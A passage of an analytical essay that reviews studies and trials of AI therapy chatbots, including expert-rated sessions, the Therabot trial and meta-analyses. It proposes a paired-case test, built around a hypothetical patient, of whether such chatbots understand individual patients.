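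The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. It did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy, but had trouble identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them towards their own insights and adapting the treatment to them. These are the skills that depend most on understanding the individual. The raters knew they were judging an AI, though, and a scale designed for audio and video recordings may not work as well for text.

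*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) had more favourable results. The study assigned 227 people to a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with an added program for clinical reasoning. Twenty-two expert clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. They rated the models with the added program above the human therapists on every skill, including guiding patients towards their own insights. The patients' ratings of the AI and human therapists did not differ significantly.

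Limbic, the company that published this account of the study, makes the added program. But the clinicians didn't know which transcripts came from its product, so their beliefs about the author are less likely to explain the result than in Herbener's study. The program also raised scores by an average of 43% over the same models without it, which is another reason to specify the system rather than conclude that language models in general can do therapy.

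Ratings like these are good evidence about techniques, because an expert can see in a transcript whether a therapist uses a technique well. They are weaker evidence about understanding a patient. Suppose a chatbot concludes that Maya left the choir because she has lost interest in singing, and Maya goes along with it because she doesn't want to discuss her former husband. The transcript might look excellent, and the clinicians couldn't tell from it that the explanation was wrong.

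### Effects on patients

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth ran the Therabot trial. As Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes, they recruited people across the United States with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, or at risk of one. They gave 106 randomly chosen participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The first group could use Therabot without limit for four weeks, with regular prompts, and could still start conversations for four more weeks without prompts.

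Over the eight weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot. They rated their *therapeutic alliance* with it (their sense of trust and collaboration) about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with human therapists.

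These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, and many people who feel bad enough to join a trial would have improved anyway. In an invented example, if the average depression score fell from 16 to 8 in the chatbot group and from 16 to 12 on the waiting list, the chatbot would account for only 4 of the 8 points. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large improvements among 299 users of another chatbot, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change the chatbot caused.

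The Therabot trial did have a comparison group, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions fell more among people given Therabot than among people on a waiting list. We can therefore be fairly confident that access to Therabot helped. But people on a waiting list also miss out on everything else that comes with a treatment, and different comparisons are needed to separate the effects of those things from the effect of the chatbot itself.

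| What might have helped | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Natural recovery | The chatbot against a waiting list |
| Attention | The chatbot against equally long chats with a program that offers no therapy |
| Belief in the treatment | The same chatbot, introduced to some patients with more confidence than to others |
| A warm style | The same advice in warm and neutral wording |
| Agreement with the patient | The same chatbot with and without instructions to question doubtful beliefs |
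| Standard exercises | The chatbot against a workbook with the same exercises |
| Understanding of this patient | Exercises the chatbot chose for this patient against those it chose for someone else with the same diagnosis |

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three explanations from Therabot's developers: the chatbot draws on established therapies, it was available at any time, and it could hold natural, personalised conversations. Jacobson also suspects that people felt comfortable because a bot wouldn't judge them. Only the personalised conversations would require much understanding of the individual.

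### Trials with an active comparison

Researchers have begun to run some of these comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as they would to a therapy chatbot, so both chatbot groups had something to confide in and could expect help.

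On a depression scale from 0 to 27, scores fell by 2.7 points more with the therapy chatbot than with no treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Neither difference reached the threshold of about 3.3 points that clinicians usually regard as meaningful. The therapy chatbot's special structure apparently added very little, but the trial was too small to be sure. The results are compatible with anything from a 2.6-point advantage for the therapy chatbot to a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT, and more than a third of the participants didn't complete the final survey.

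In a pilot trial that tested warmth more directly, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025, *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*) assigned 60 Afghan women to a waiting list, ordinary GPT-4, or GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group using the supportive version than in the other two. Both versions used the same underlying model, so greater knowledge of depression doesn't explain the difference. The supportive version's manner is the obvious explanation, though the instructions could also have changed its questions or advice.

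In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing personalisation. They gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either an AI app that tailored CBT material to them or a workbook with fixed material. After six weeks, people had used the app far more than the workbook, but overall symptoms had improved by a similar amount in both groups. Users who tried the app's personalised clinical features improved more on anxiety and well-being, but they chose to use those features, so they may have been more motivated from the start.

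Pooled results are also modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials of generative chatbots, which compose their replies. They reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter calculation could not rule out zero effect. The effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. Patients reported no stronger therapeutic alliance with the generative chatbots than with other conversational programs. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.

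Longer studies are less encouraging. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review of 18 trials in which the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and had mostly disappeared three months after treatment. Yesil (2026) also reports, in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

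### Helping someone without understanding them

A treatment can work because its designers understood something about depression in general, even if nothing in the treatment understands the person who receives it. An antidepressant can relieve depression without understanding the patient. McFadyen and colleagues' workbook didn't understand its readers either, yet they improved about as much as the people with the app.

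Simple chatbots can help too. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found the strongest and most reliable effect on depression for chatbots that select from stored replies. Chatbots that follow fixed rules had a smaller but significant effect. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The stored-reply chatbots resemble LOOK-UP more than EQUATION, and hardly anyone would say they understand a patient.

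Another review, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, pooled two comparisons between MYLO, a conversational self-help program, and a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. MYLO had no reliable advantage for depression, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. Still, putting a problem into words may itself help, even if the listener is a very simple program.

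A successful trial is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot that understands its patients has a 0.8 probability of doing better than a waiting list, and that a warm, always available chatbot without such understanding has a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a successful trial would raise the probability that the chatbot understands its patients from 0.20 to only 0.25. The same result is strong evidence that the chatbot is useful, which is what a health service mainly wants to know.

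Failure is also weak evidence. A therapist may understand a patient perfectly and still be unable to help, because the patient has lost a job or a child. The mothers who didn't benefit over a year may have used their chatbot very little or not been distressed to begin with.

Understanding still matters for unusual cases. Standard advice to rejoin a choir may help most depressed people who have given up singing, so a chatbot that always gives it could have good average results even if it harmed some patients, including Maya.

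### The missing test

A better test would use patients whose circumstances the researchers know. Trained actors could play them over several sessions, as they already do in medical schools. Clinicians would write the cases in pairs, identical except for one fact that ought to change the care. Other experts would independently describe good care for each case, and the researchers would keep only the pairs on which these experts agreed.

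**Hidden changes.** In the fourth session, Maya mentions in passing that her former husband has joined the choir. In the other version, the new member is a neighbour. A chatbot that understands her should reconsider its advice only in the first version. It should also keep the same advice if rehearsals move from Tuesday to Thursday and she is free on both days. In a harder version, Maya reveals who joined only if the chatbot asks why she has gone quiet about singing. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* proposes a division of work between AI and human therapists in which the therapists deal with contradictions and judge when a patient's account is unreliable. Some cases should therefore include an inconsistent account.

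After each session, the researchers ask a copy of the chatbot what would change if some fact were different. Would Maya go back if her former husband left? Would she enjoy a different choir? What if she had stopped singing a year before the divorce? They use a copy so that the questions don't give the chatbot hints for the next session.

**Cases where good care means disagreeing.** Maya says she should give up singing for good because everyone in the choir thought she was terrible. Two sessions earlier, she said the conductor had offered her a solo. A good therapist would gently bring this up. In the paired case, the conductor had asked her to leave because she couldn't sing in tune, so her belief has some basis and the therapist should help her cope with the disappointment. The test needs both cases because a chatbot that had learned to challenge everything would pass a test with only mistaken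 patients.

The researchers should count a pair as correct only if the chatbot handles both cases well. A chatbot that always gives the standard advice, or always agrees, gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs. One that guesses between two possible responses gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. One that responds correctly 90% of the time, independently in each case, gets 81% of the pairs right on average. With 20 pairs, a guesser has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of getting 15 or more right.

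This design deals with most of the rival explanations. A warm style is the same in both versions of a case, so it can't help a chatbot tell them apart. The actors aren't ill, so neither attention nor belief in the treatment can make them better. Human therapists should take the same test, with blinded scoring, because nobody knows how well they would do. The cases would have to be new each time, or developers could train their systems on them.

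Unlike actors following a script, real patients often don't know why they do things. Researchers could therefore also test whether the chatbot can predict what real patients will do before their next session, such as whether Maya will try the exercise and what might stop her. They would compare its predictions with those of a copy that had instead read the transcripts of another patient with the same diagnosis. If reading Maya's own transcripts didn't improve the predictions, the chatbot would have learned about depressed people in general but not about her.

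### The verdict on each account

On an ability-based account, the best systems understand how to use standard CBT techniques, at least within a single session. Clinicians' blinded ratings support this claim for models with Limbic's added program, but not for chatbots in general.

The case that Hull and colleagues' chatbot understands depression is reasonable but less direct. The chatbot used a larger share of clinical content with people whose symptoms were more severe, although it couldn't see their questionnaire scores, so it must have picked up something related to severity from the conversations. But recognising how depressed someone is requires less than understanding how the parts of depression affect one another.

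The available evidence doesn't show whether these systems understand the individual patient. Herbener's chatbot was weak at adapting to individuals, Limbic's clinicians saw no such weakness in its product, and neither study could check a chatbot's picture of a patient against the facts.

On a model-based account, the question is open for all three targets, because the trials and ratings measured only what chatbots did. A direct test would look for an internal representation of why Maya left the choir, change it from "lost interest" to "avoiding her former husband", and see whether the advice changed accordingly.

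A requirement about causal history is easier to meet. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from talking to her. It has never talked to another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in the same state. If we think the system understands Alex and not Alex B., the reason must be its history. A chatbot that has spent weeks talking with a patient has the required causal connection to her, but ChatGPT had no such connection to anyone in Hatch and colleagues' vignettes.

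The strictest accounts require shared experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that truly understanding a grieving person may involve feeling something of what grief is like. There is no accepted way to tell whether a chatbot feels anything, so on such an account we have no good reason to say that it understands grief, however much its patients' symptoms improve. But the requirement can be too strict. If a therapist must have suffered the same kind of loss, many good therapists don't understand many of their patients.

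A more moderate version requires only that the therapist be able to imagine the loss by drawing on other experiences, which would include most human therapists but still exclude a system that feels nothing. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that understanding consists of having the right internal model, and that experience is only how people acquire it. A chatbot might then come to understand grief from the many accounts bereaved people have written, if those accounts contain enough to build the model.
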